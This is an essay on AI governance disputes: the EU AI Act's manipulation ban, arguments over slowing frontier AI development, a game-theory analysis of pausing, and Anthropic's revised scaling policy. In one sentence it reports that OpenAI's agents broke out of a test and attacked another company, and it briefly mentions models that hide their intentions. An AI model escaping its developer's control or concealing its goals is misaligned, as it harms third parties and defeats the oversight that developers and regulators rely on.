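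Article 5 of the EU AI Act prohibits AI systems that distort people's behaviour through subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, but only if this causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. An app that used the same techniques to get patients to take their pills might not break the ban.

People then have to agree on what counts as significant harm. Suppose a gambling app manipulates a player into spending €200 more each month. One official may regard this as a small loss that the player can afford. Another may think the player has lost some control over his life, and that this is serious even for a rich man. The two officials disagree about whether what the app does is on the list, even though they agree about what it does.

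The exceptions can also reopen disputes over ends. Article 5 restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places, but allows it under strict conditions for purposes such as preventing a terrorist attack. Two governments that disagree about whether a separatist movement is a terrorist group could accept the same exception and use it very differently.

### How fast to release stronger systems

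In the summer of 2026, AI companies and governments argued about how quickly developers should build and release stronger systems. On 28 July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools needed to slow AI development if that ever became necessary (Fortune, 2026). They warned that companies believed they could be close to automating AI research, and that the effect on the speed of progress was hard to predict (text reproduced by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*).

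Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had signed the statement. In September he went further, arguing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that companies should slow the improvement of their models now so that work on safety could catch up. He also wants the benefits soon. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

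Amodei has a third end, national advantage. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his condition that a slowdown must not let China overtake the United States and its allies. He believes an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk, and that limits on selling advanced chips to China would help protect the American lead. If these predictions are right, a slowdown would greatly improve safety and slightly delay the benefits, with little or no loss of national advantage.

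President Trump rejected the idea and put national advantage first. Alberto's newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes his reply that "whoever wins AI wins". It also reports that Chinese leader Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook".

Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, implied in September that the whole industry didn't need to slow down, and pointed out that Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. A month earlier he had urged the US to lower barriers to open models, which anyone can download and modify. Supporters of open access often value it because it lets researchers and small firms use AI without a large company's permission. Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, reports that Anthropic is concerned about cyberattacks and biological attacks and says it "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights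 models". A company can't recall downloaded copies of a model the way it can withdraw one that runs on its own computers.

### Ends and predictions in the dispute over pace

Suppose a million people would die because waiting a year delayed new treatments, and an AI catastrophe would kill 100 million. If only these deaths count, waiting is better when it lowers the probability of the catastrophe by more than one percentage point. Alice thinks a year of safety research would lower it by three points and Bob thinks by 0.2 points, so they disagree about a prediction. Carol accepts Bob's figure but still wants to wait, because she also counts the billions of people who might never be born after a catastrophe. She and Bob disagree about whose interests count, which research on safety methods won't settle.

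Amodei's dispute with some of his critics is mostly about predictions. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he argued that the size of the risk depends heavily on how people build and govern AI, and he thinks the right choices can make it very small. Mowshowitz replied on 2 December in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. He agreed that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects, but considered even Anthropic's standards woefully inadequate for what it was trying to build. Both men want people to survive and enjoy the benefits of AI. If Amodei came to believe that careful work would still leave a 20% chance of disaster, he would have a strong reason to want more than a slowdown.

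The evidence for such predictions is limited, because nobody can run repeated trials of an AI catastrophe. Smaller incidents and the opinions of people who know the systems can still help. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, who wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". His warning carries some weight because a slowdown could reduce his own company's income, though a company that is already ahead might also gain from one.

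Trump's refusal could come from either kind of disagreement. Someone could ask him whether he would accept a slowdown if inspectors confirmed that China was slowing down equally. If he said yes, he would be objecting mainly because he expected China not to comply. If he said no, he might want a larger lead over China or faster economic growth, and better inspections wouldn't persuade him.

People who say they agree about slowing down may also have different methods in mind. The July statement called for the ability to slow down later, while Amodei wanted capabilities to improve more slowly now. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that Musk did not expect research itself to slow and suggested that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would help if the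 main danger is criminals using a released model. It would do little about a system that escapes its developer's control before release, as OpenAI's agents did that summer when they broke out of a test and attacked another company.

A slowdown also needs an agreed way to end. In a statement that the New York State Assembly (2026) published in September, the sponsors of three state AI safety laws asked the companies to work together until progress on safety had "demonstrably surpassed" the pace of their race. That requires a way to measure safety. A developer might count the dangerous requests that its model refuses, while a critic might want proof that the model isn't hiding its intentions, so they could support the same slowdown and then disagree about when it should end.

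### A promise to pause

Even a company that would like to slow down has to consider what its rivals will do. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the companies as converging on the view that none of them can afford to slow down alone. Suppose a company values the possible results as follows, counting both safety and its own position:

| | Rival slows | Rival races |
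|---|---|---|
| Company slows | 10 | 2 |
| Company races | 8 | 4 |

The company would rather slow down if its rival does too, so this isn't strictly a prisoner's dilemma. It should slow down only if it thinks there is more than a 50% chance that the rival will. Suppose another company cares more about its market position and values racing ahead of a slower rival at 12 instead of 8. That company does better by racing whatever the rival does, so it faces a true prisoner's dilemma. Only the first company would slow down if it were confident that its rival would.

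Anthropic once had a rule that didn't depend on this calculation. In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, it promised to pause if its models became more capable than its safeguards could handle. It dropped that promise in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The policy still sets out safeguards for models that reach particular levels of capability and risk.

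The table shows why a consequentialist might approve of the change. If the rival is sure to race, slowing down is worth 2 and racing is worth 4. Pausing alone might also leave the most capable systems in the hands of a less careful company, which would be worse by Anthropic's own standard of safety.

The change has two serious drawbacks. First, Anthropic has to judge whether its lead is significant, and it makes more money if it decides the lead is too small to justify a pause. A fixed rule is supposed to prevent the self-serving errors this invites. Second, if two equally advanced companies both pause only when they have a significant lead, neither will pause, even if both have inadequate safeguards and would gladly slow down together. A promise to pause whenever the other does, backed by inspections, would avoid this second problem.

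The old promise was also less reliable than it looked, because Anthropic could rewrite it without anyone else's consent. A rival that had based its plans on the promise could not have enforced it.

Amodei's September proposals would supply some of what was missing. Companies would give outside evaluators ongoing access, much like that of employees, so that the evaluators could check whether the companies were following their stated safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed to this, and OpenAI said it would do the same. If the first company were 30% confident that its rival would slow down, racing would be worth 5.2 on average and slowing down 4.4. If evaluators raised that confidence to 80%, slowing down would be worth 8.4 and racing 7.2.

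Inspections wouldn't be enough to make the company that values racing ahead at 12 slow down. A law that fined it the equivalent of more than 2 points for racing would make slowing down the better choice whatever its rival did, without changing what the company wants. In his November essay, Amodei proposed principles for AI legislation. But an American law would not bind developers in China, so the United States would face a similar choice. Its decision would depend partly on whether it expected China to slow down too.
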